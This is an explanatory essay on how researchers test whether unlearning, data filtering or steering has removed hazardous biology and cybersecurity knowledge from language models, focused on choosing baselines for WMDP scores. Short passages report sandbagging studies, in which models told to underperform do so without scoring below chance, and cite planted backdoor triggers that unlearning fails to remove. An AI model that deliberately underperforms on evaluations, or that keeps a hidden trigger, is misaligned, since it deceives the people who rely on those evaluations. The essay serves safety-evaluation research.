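# Choosing the baseline when testing whether a dangerous capability is gone

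## Why a claim of absence needs a comparison

Some of what large language models learn from their training text could help a person develop a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers try to remove such capabilities from a model, or to keep the model from acquiring them, and then test whether they succeeded. Because no test can observe an absence directly, the tester measures something, usually a score on a set of questions, and compares it with a *baseline*, the state that counts as not having the capability. The same measurement can lead to the opposite verdict if the tester chooses a different baseline.

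In a typical case, described in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) applied a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge to Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a set of four-option questions about offensive cybersecurity fell from 44% to 27%. That is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, but it isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

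Supporting that conclusion also requires the score of a model that never had the knowledge and the score of the treated model after some further training. The guessing rate only approximates the first score, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without knowing the subject.

The treated model's 27% on the hazardous questions is weak evidence about its hazardous knowledge in particular, because it had lost the ability to answer four-option questions on almost any subject. Its score on MMLU, a general examination in 57 subjects, fell from 60% to 23%. On 100 harmless cybersecurity questions, its score fell from 97% to 25%, which is also what a model would get by always giving the same letter if the correct letters were evenly spread. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports a different result for the larger Llama-3-70B, treated with a different method.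 Its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, within about a point of the first model's, but its MMLU score barely moved, from 75.2% to 75.0%.

Further training can overturn a finding that a capability is gone. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning lowered a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues then trained the treated model on five examples, none of them from the material it was supposed to have lost, and its score rose to 62.4%. Five such examples can hardly have taught it that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

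### Weights, activations and three kinds of intervention

A language model computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. For each input text, the components of the network compute further numbers, called *activations*. The weights contain everything the model has retained from training, and the activations carry the part used for a particular input. *Fine-tuning* is additional training on a smaller body of text, and it changes the weights.

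Developers can intervene after training, before it, or while the model runs.

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities, though authors differ on what exactly they guarantee. The *forget set* is the training data whose effect they want to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest; in practice they often work with a sample of each. The *original model* is the model before the treatment, and the *unlearned model* is the model after it. In both the cybersecurity case and the biology case above, the treatment was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), one of the most widely used methods. RMU fine-tunes the model to make this quantity small:

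$$L = \|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text $x_f$ towards $c\,u$, a fixed random vector. The second keeps the activations on retain-set text $x_r$ near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If the training succeeds, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous question.

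A model unlearned with RMU behaves differently from one that never studied the subject. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 10,000 on hazardous text and about 100 on harmless text from the same fields, but did not rise on general text. A model without training in virology would also predict virology papers less well, but it is hard to believe that its perplexity would be 10,000 times higher. RMU scrambles the model's processing of a subject, and a test based only on wrong answers cannot distinguish that from ignorance.

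The second approach is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped between 8% and 10% of all documents. These models come close to the ideal of a model that never had the capability, although a filter can miss things. They can still use hazardous information when a user puts it in the prompt, so a model can lack a fact and still have the capability that depends on it.

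*Steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues did this with gemma-2-2b, a small open model, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts, to find the parts related to hazardous topics. Changing those parts reduced the model's ability to answer hazardous questions.

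### What WMDP measures

Most scores in this field come from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Evaluators usually take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and the score is the share of correct answers.

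WMDP's public questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so WMDP covers knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, borders on it or forms a component of it. It also withholds 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, but both sets share a format, so any weakness in that format affects both.

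Li, Pan and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues likewise treat the biology questions as a test of factual knowledge, because real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as using tools.

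Others draw stronger conclusions from low scores. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary for general readers, states that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", citing chance-level scores and failed attempts to extract answers by adversarial prompting. Li, Pan and colleagues had also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a probe can find only what reaches the activations, so it can miss information that is still in the weights.

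### Outputs, weights and further training

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between claims about what the model outputs, what its weights store, and what it could do after modest further training.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes a model's outputs while leaving its weights exactly as they were. A detector monitors the activations, and when they suggest a forbidden topic, the system answers "I don't know". This took a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 32.8% to 0%, which is well below the guessing rate because "I don't know" always counts as wrong. The 0% is informative if users can reach the model only through this system, but not if the weights are released, since anyone who had them could run the model without the detector and get the original 32.8%.

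Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They took facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining should not teach the model the remaining facts, so any that reappear were probably hidden in the weights. For knowledge from the model's original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure also needs a baseline, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, guessing would reach 42% of its accuracy. The 88% result is far above that, which strongly suggests that the unlearning methods hid most of the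 information.

A model that truly lacks some knowledge can still learn it, so the effect of further training has to be tested separately. In a *relearning test*, a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the capability returns, or how fast. The result depends heavily on the training. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models stayed substantially below the original on WMDP after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues found that the same kind of text quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard that works by disrupting activations, but that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning even on biothreat-related text. A claim about further training therefore has to name the data and the amount. It also needs a comparison. If a skill returns after 500 steps, nobody can say whether that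 is fast without knowing how long a model takes to learn it for the first time. Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable comparison the main problem with measuring relearning speed.

### False absence and false presence

A test can produce a *false absence*, indicating that the capability is gone when it is still there, or a *false presence*, indicating that the capability is there when it is not.

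A false claim of absence mostly harms the public, because a developer may release a dangerous model believing it is safe. The harm is greatest when the developer publishes the weights, since nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. A company that keeps the weights private can still withdraw the model or add other safeguards.

A false presence leads people to reject a method that works. This first harms the researchers and developers who abandon it, and then everyone else if its replacement is weaker. Feng and colleagues show how this can happen. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about fictitious authors, then tested it on other questions from the same collection. Phi-1.5 came out before anyone had invented those authors, so its original training data could not have included them. Its accuracy on the unseen questions still rose significantly, apparently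 because of regularities in how the questions were written. A tester who saw that rise in an unlearned model might well have concluded that forgotten knowledge had come back.

A developer about to publish a model's weights has more reason to worry about wrongly concluding that a capability is gone. That is a reason to demand strong evidence, but not to use a badly chosen baseline. If every method fails a test, the test cannot help the developer choose between a good method and a bad one.

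### Baselines inside and outside the network

A tester may have to choose a baseline both outside and inside the network. The outside baseline is a model or score that represents never having had the capability. Shkabrii and colleagues use different baselines for different benchmarks. For fictitious authors, news articles and books, their target is the behaviour of a *reference model*, which is trained without the forget set. For WMDP, it is 25%, the score expected from guessing. Retraining a large model without every hazardous document is very expensive, so testers usually have to use the guessing rate.

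Researchers often look for the components behind a capability by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activation with another value and seeing what changes. Later components will compute with whatever they receive, so researchers have to choose a value to stand for "this part contributes nothing". Even zero, which seems the obvious choice, may be a value that the component never normally produces, and the network can then fail for reasons unrelated to the capability.

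Unlearning methods also involve a choice of this kind. One version of the paper by Li, Pan and colleagues calls their method CUT, which *Exploration Hacking* treats as another name for RMU. In that version, the researchers gave the model the prompt "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic, then the same prompt with "an expert", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They used the difference as the target, treating it as the direction of not knowing. RMU, as researchers now usually describe it, uses a random vector instead. Neither target is obviously right. A knowledgeable model that reads a prompt about a novice may be representing a novice without losing any knowledge, and a random vector may represent nothing.

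The table lists the baselines that a tester may have to choose, and the question that each one answers.

| Baseline | Where the tester chooses it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Floor score | Outside | What would a model without the knowledge score on this test? |
| Replacement value in an ablation (zero, an average, a value from another input, or a fitted constant) | Inside | What should a component output when it contributes nothing? |
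| Neutral point for steering | Inside | At what point along a direction in the activations does the capability stop having an effect? |
| Reference model | Outside | How does a model behave if it never saw the forget set? |
| First-time learner in a relearning test | Outside | How much would the same fine-tuning teach a model that starts without the capability? |
| Margin around the reference | Outside | How large a difference from the reference still counts as absence? |

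## Stating what is supposed to be absent

Before choosing a baseline, a tester has to state what the model is supposed to lack. "The model has unlearned offensive cybersecurity" is too vague to test. It could mean that the model no longer gives the right answers (the *output claim*), that it matches a model retrained without the relevant data (the *retraining claim*), that its weights hold no information about the answers (the *information claim*), or that relearning the capability would take as much training as learning it the first time (the *relearning claim*). Each claim needs its own comparison, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

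### The output claim: the model does not produce the answer

The output claim is that the model does no better on a particular set of questions, asked in a particular way, than a model without the knowledge would, so the comparison is the floor score. Of the four claims, this one takes the least work to test, and a low WMDP score is direct evidence for it. It is also the easiest to satisfy without removing anything, since a model that replies "I don't know" to every question about viruses meets it even if its weights still contain the knowledge.

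Researchers sometimes offer evidence for the output claim as if it supported the information claim. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves every weight of the original model unchanged. Small added networks read the activations in the model's last few layers and reduce some of them when the text concerns a forbidden subject. The researchers asked the system adversarially worded questions about real people and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in its replies. The score was 0.052, against 0.250 for the next-best method, and they conclude that "the knowledge is gone, not merely harder to reach". The result is good evidence for the output claim, since adversarial wording did not recover the answers. But the weights are unchanged, so, as with the system that answered "I don't know", the result is no evidence for the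 information claim.

### The retraining claim: the model matches one that never saw the data

The retraining claim grew out of privacy law. People in the European Union can demand that a company delete their personal data, and machine learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models too, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) recounts. The obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch without that person's data. This is expensive, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure with the same result.

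Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition of "the same result". Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is *exact* if

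$$P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R)$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on $R$. It is *approximate* if the two distributions are close:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\,P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a measure of distance and $\tau$ is the largest distance the tester will tolerate. One popular version limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The tester can measure the distance between the models' weights, or only between their outputs on a chosen set of prompts.

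The choice between weights and outputs matters because a model can match the reference model's outputs and still relearn the missing capability faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs in both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by outputs, the retraining claim held almost exactly. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model, so the relearning claim failed. Another model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, relearned at nearly the reference model's speed. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore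 have come from its old weights, and comparing outputs could not detect it. Exact unlearning in the weights would have ruled out this advantage, because models with the same distribution of weights respond the same way to fine-tuning.

A model can also meet the retraining claim while failing the output claim. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a phone number. A model that was not trained on the number may still generate it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers from other data. If the retrained model answers a question correctly, the unlearned model should too, and a refusal counts against the retraining claim.

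### The information claim: the weights say nothing about the answer

Deeb and Roger state the information claim as a condition on the weights, and explain it with the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Suppose that it had been 1949 instead, and that the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different in the two cases. They may differ because training involves chance, but not because the answer changed. In symbols:

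$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

$Y$ is the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ is the weights after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $I$ is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a coin toss decided between the two years, $H(Y)$ is one bit. If even a perfect analyst of the unlearned weights could guess the year no better than chance, the mutual information is zero and the claim holds. If the weights always reveal the year, the mutual information is one bit. If they always justify 90% confidence in one of the years, it is about 0.53 bits, and the claim fails even though the analyst is sometimes wrong.

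The comparison is therefore between the model's weights and those the same process would have produced if the answer had been different. Nobody can retrain a large model for every possible answer, so testers instead try to extract the answer from the weights. If they succeed much more often than chance, without learning the answer from somewhere else, the claim that the information is absent is false. One correct reply does not show this, because a model with no information will still pick 1948 about half the time. If testers fail, the information is probably absent, but a better method might still find it.

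Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge about the World Health Organization is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning should not remove that knowledge. The restriction makes the definition hard to apply to skills. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the same work, Roger argues that most skills depend on information that developers could remove in the same way. Writing Python code, for example, requires knowing Python's syntax. This argument is convincing for a programming language, whose rules are partly arbitrary, but less so for a skill such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, which may draw on many facts that are partly guessable from one another.

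Whether the retraining claim implies the information claim depends on where the fact appears. If the year appears only in the forget set, and nothing else in the data is evidence for it, the retain set would be the same whichever year was right. Exact unlearning then guarantees that the weights contain no information about the year. If a retained document also gives the year, the retrained model may encode it, so the retraining claim can hold while the information claim fails.

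### The relearning claim: recovery costs as much as first learning

The relearning claim matters most to a developer who publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune them. The claim holds if the unlearned model shows no savings, which means that, to reach a given score, it needs as much of the same fine-tuning as a model that never had the capability.

A model can meet the relearning claim and still contain the answer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a model with a single adjustable number, $\theta$. The answer to its only hazardous question is either +1 or −1, and $\theta$ is the model's prediction. Starting from zero, the model trains once on the answer and then on a series of harmless examples, each of which pulls $\theta$ back towards zero. If every update moves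 $\theta$ halfway to its target and there are ten harmless examples, $\theta$ ends at about ±0.0005, which is practically the same prediction as that of a model that never saw the answer. It also takes just as long to fine-tune. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, both models need 22 steps to get within 0.1 of the answer. Yet the sign of $\theta$ always matches the sign of the answer, so the weights still hold the full one bit of information.

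Models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, and fine-tuning can change some of these models much faster than others. Rosati and colleagues prove that the amount of information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. A model could therefore give the same outputs as a reference model, hold no more information about the forget set, and still relearn it faster.

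A commenter on Roger's post similarly suggests that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap of just the right shape, which a small amount of fine-tuning would quickly fill. Roger doubts that such a gap would be safe. If someone made it by replacing every fact with its opposite, for example, an attacker could notice the pattern and reverse the answers. This reply is fair for that example, because the information would still be there in another form, but it does not show that every model that relearns quickly contains hidden answers.

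### Which claim deserves the name "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues argue that only the retraining claim should be called "machine unlearning", mainly because it has a definite target. Once someone has specified the forget set, the retrained model determines what counts as success. A request to forget how to make bombs leaves open whether the model should also lose the relevant chemistry. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his books or discussions of the film adaptations. These are policy questions, and the answers will differ between applications.

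They also argue that the shared name leads to bad measurement. Many papers state deletion as the goal and then report how rarely the model gives the original answers, treating a lower rate as always better. But a retrained model may get some of those answers partly right from other data, so a method that pushes the score to zero can leave the model further from the retrained one. They classify training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal, and scrambling its activations (as RMU does) as obfuscation.

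They apply this standard to four benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of questions about fictitious authors, and its designers compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each question they calculate how probable the model finds the correct answer relative to wrong ones, then test whether the two models' values follow the same distribution. This fits the retraining claim, but several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and checked only whether the original answers had disappeared.
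- MUSE, which covers news articles and books, is mixed. Its privacy test uses a retrained model to judge how easily an attacker could tell that a text was in the training data. Its tests for memorised text and knowledge count the words that the model's output shares with the original, and treat a lower count as better without comparing the result with a retrained model.
- RWKU covers knowledge about the real world and has no retrained model. Its probes include adversarial questions, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge.
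- WMDP has no retrained model either, and its target is not a defined part of the training data. Yoon and colleagues say that it measures the suppression of a capability.

Their reading of WMDP is accurate, but it is not an objection to using the benchmark for safety, because its designers wanted to reduce hazardous knowledge, not delete particular documents. The objection applies to citing a low WMDP score as proof that a model matches a retrained one or that its weights contain none of that knowledge.

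Yoon and colleagues concede to their critics that withholding an answer is often enough when the only goal is to control what users see. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and comparison. When retraining is not feasible, they ask researchers to name and justify a substitute.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw much the same distinction but assign the names the other way round. They call removing the influence of the forget set "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the forget set illustrates. They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. The forget set contains a star and two circles, and the rest of the data contains several more circles but few stars. A model retrained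 without the forget set still recognises circles, including the two it never saw, but gets the star wrong. Unlearning in their sense requires matching a model retrained without any circles or stars. They classify the removal of dangerous knowledge, including the WMDP work, as unlearning, whereas Yoon and colleagues would not call it that.

A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "unlearning" in a 2026 paper what the researchers are promising, and the comparison they state is a better guide.

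### What a developer worried about misuse needs

A developer worried about misuse wants to know whether the model can help someone cause harm, whichever documents it learned from. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines unlearning for content regulation as removing unwanted knowledge "regardless of which subset of training data led to acquiring it". Lee and colleagues likewise treat the forget set as a collection of examples of the unwanted capability, and these examples need not come from the training data.

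For this developer, the retraining claim can be true but useless. Suppose a forget set contains 1,000 virology papers and the training data includes 50,000 others on the same subjects. A model retrained without the 1,000 would know almost as much virology as before, so an unlearning method could meet the claim by doing almost nothing. Deeb and Roger reject a common privacy test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, for a related reason. A model can know a dangerous fact without having seen that particular text.

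Triantafillou and colleagues propose a broader comparison, with a model retrained without any example of the behaviour. This comes much closer to what the developer wants, but it is hard to identify those examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which unwanted text often appeared inside otherwise harmless documents. Some capabilities also have no clearly defined set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't work for very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because a model can acquire these from many different kinds of example.

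### Derived capabilities

Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for a competence that plausibly comes from the forget set but extends beyond the examples in it. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to remove their influence. Making the model refuse those particular problems would satisfy the output claim. But if the copied solutions had also made the model better at mathematics in general, it would still solve new problems that the retrained model could not. A tester who asked only about the original problems would miss this, so Yoon and colleagues recommend adding new tasks that depend on the same skill and comparing the results with the retrained model's.

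Deliberately corrupted training data can produce a real example of a derived capability. An attacker may plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. This behaviour is derived because the model need not repeat any of the planted text. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Martin Pawelczyk and others in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects, even when the forget set consisted of the planted examples.

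A dangerous capability can also derive from data that the developer meant to keep, in which case even exact unlearning leaves it in place. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that knows a tiger as a big, striped cat. If the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows about cats, size and stripes, and it needs the last two to recognise a zebra. A user can therefore describe a tiger in a prompt, and the model can reason about it. More worryingly, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, high school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, although a formula alone does not enable anyone to make one. Removing all of school chemistry would prevent this, but the loss would be unacceptable. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard the rebuilding of hazardous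 skills from harmless knowledge as a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure, and consider privacy its most viable use.

Models can sometimes make such inferences without help from the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, and no single document identified it. Afterwards, the model could say that the place was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning or having any of the distances in the prompt.

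This proves that a model can learn a fact even when every explicit statement of it has been removed from the training data. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the tasks used simple hidden facts and thousands of clues, and the ability was still unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also scored low on proxy questions about biological threats, so these models did not recover most of that knowledge from the permitted data at their size. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every hidden-fact task given to both, and Roger expects rediscovery to become a larger problem as models grow more capable.

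A developer who relies on the retraining claim should therefore also test the reference model for the dangerous capability. If the reference model has it, an unlearned model that matches the reference perfectly will have it too.

The table gives the comparison that each claim requires and the evidence that would refute it.

| Claim | Required comparison | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
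| Output: the model does not produce the answer | The score that a model without the knowledge would get on the same questions | The model scores clearly above that level, on the original questions or on any rewording or translation that the claim covers |
| Retraining: the model matches one trained without the forget set | Models retrained on the retain set, with a stated distance and tolerance | The distance exceeds the tolerance, whether the unlearned model knows more than the retrained models or refuses questions that they answer |
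| Information: the weights say nothing about the answer | The weights that the same process would produce if the answer were different | Someone recovers the answer from the weights more often than guessing allows, without learning it from another source |
| Relearning: recovery costs as much as first learning | A model that never had the capability, given the same fine-tuning | The unlearned model reaches the same score with less training |

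## Finding the score of a model that does not know

Testing the output claim requires a floor score, which researchers usually take to be 25% for four-option questions. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) counts any score below 35% as forgetting, because a pure guesser can score above 25% by chance. Its smallest group of test questions has about 184, so a guesser's score would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points, and three standard deviations above 25% is just under 35%.

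This calculation allows for luck, but it assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without documents on biological threats did not guess at random, and they scored about 40% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. They scored about 34% on a subset without the most guessable questions, and about the guessing rate when the researchers hid the answer options. A tester who assumed a floor of 25% would have concluded from the 40% score that these models knew a good deal about the subject.

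### Clues in the answer options

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is often the longest, probably because the question's writer had to make it precise enough to be correct. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, according to O'Brien and colleagues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, and also reports that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time.

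To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the four answer options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), whereas independent random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. The researchers removed those 405, leaving 868. The table shows the effect on their own models' scores.

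| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed questions | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Trained with the strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Trained with the weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Clues inflated the filtered models' scores, but the 405 removed questions probably tested some knowledge as well. The unfiltered model led the strongly filtered model by 24 points on those questions and by less than 9 on the rest. It would have had little advantage on the 405 if clues alone explained how models answered them. Someone who knows biology can sometimes pick out the only true statement among four without seeing the question, so the 50% to 55% that knowledgeable models scored from the options alone is too high to use as a floor.

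O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options together. They calculated the probability the model gave to the text of each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. This does not work for questions that depend on seeing the list, such as those with "All of the above" as an option, so they excluded 197 questions and kept 1,076. The filtered models scored at chance on this version, which is good evidence that most of their 40% came from the format. The researchers also checked whether these models were unused to multiple-choice tests. Practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by only about 2 points each on the 868 questions.

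Clues in the answer options can also make knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attempt to restore an unlearned model's knowledge. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and for 14% of the other 7. The sample is small, but some of the apparent recovery may have come from the model returning to picking long answers.

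### Answers that the model knows from elsewhere

A retrained model can answer some questions using what it learned from other data, which raises the floor for the retraining claim. Shkabrii and colleagues looked for a question about a fictitious author that would illustrate forgetting. The retrained model correctly answered the first two candidates, about the author's gender and birthplace, so the researchers had to use the third, about the occupations of the author's parents.

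A model can score well on questions it was never trained on. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and reference models on only 900 of them. The reference models answered 77% to 85% of the other 100 correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for the models trained on all 1,000. The baseline for this test was therefore around 80%. A model that scored 25% after unlearning would have lost much more than it learned from those 100 questions.

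A model trained without the texts that WMDP supplies as a forget set might still score above 25%, because those texts don't seem to cover many of the cybersecurity questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. It also examined five of the cybersecurity matches, and only one involved the same knowledge. In another, the shared word was "Downloads", which appeared in the text only as part of a web address. *SHRED* estimates that the texts could have taught the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are far too few for a reliable estimate, but more than half of the cybersecurity questions had no keyword match, and so no obvious source in the forget set.

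A model retrained without those particular texts might therefore score almost as well as the original on the cybersecurity questions, so its score is too high a baseline for a developer worried about misuse.

### A preference for one letter

Some models favour a particular letter, especially when they are damaged or unsure. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of questions on which the model answers with letter $\ell$, and $p_\ell$ the share on which $\ell$ is correct. If the model's choice has nothing to do with the content of the options, its expected score is

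$$\sum_\ell q_\ell\, p_\ell$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that does not know the answers has an expected score of 25% if it picks each letter equally often or if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. Otherwise its expected score can be higher or lower. If C is correct on 30% of the questions, a model that always answers C scores 30% without reading them.

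*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) found a strong preference of this kind in Llama-3-8B. When told to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options, the model chose E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. Compared with its honest attempt, its accuracy on physics questions rose by 32.7 points where the correct answer was E and fell by 22.7 points where it was A. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), cautions that the preference for E and F might partly reflect how the benchmark's writers ordered the options.

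Testers can correct for a model's preference for certain letters by asking each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that the right answer appears once in each position. A model that chooses only by letter then scores exactly 25%. Rotation does not remove clues in the wording, such as a right answer that is longer than the other options.

Reordering the answer options can also reveal knowledge that a fixed order hides. Khan and colleagues reordered the options of science questions that their unlearned models had apparently forgotten. The unlearned models then answered 25% of these questions correctly, which could easily be mistaken for guessing, but the reference model answered only 6% correctly.

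### Scores below the guessing rate

A score well below 25% usually needs an explanation other than especially thorough forgetting. Cacioli borrows an idea from clinical psychology, where examiners use forced-choice questions to detect faked memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers scores at about chance, so someone who scores far below chance must be recognising the right answers in order to avoid them.

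Language models can do this too. When Cacioli told Qwen-2.5-7B to pick the option least likely to be correct, it scored 2.4% on economics questions, where guessing would give 10%. But when he simply told the three models he tested to underperform, none scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. A model can therefore underperform on purpose without scoring suspiciously low.

Some unlearning methods train the model to give wrong answers, which changes its answers without making it ignorant. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) objects that such a model has only learned a wrong label, and that its errors leak information to an attacker. One of the six methods Khan and colleagues compared works this way. On their main model, it produced the lowest forget-set accuracy at every training strength, so a ranking by lowest score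 would put it first. At the highest strength, it also left the model furthest from the reference.

How much a model's wrong answers reveal depends on the number of options. With two options, a model that is always wrong reveals the correct answer. With four, it rules out one option, so a person who knows the model is always wrong can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. If the four options were equally likely to begin with, ruling one out provides $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42, of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer.

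A low score doesn't prove that the model knows the answers. Suppose that the longest of four options is correct 46% of the time, and that unlearning has taught a model to avoid long options. If it chooses evenly among the other three, it will score 54% ÷ 3 = 18% without knowing any biology. To tell whether a model is avoiding correct answers or just long ones, a tester has to look at which wrong options it picks.

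### Refusals and missing letters

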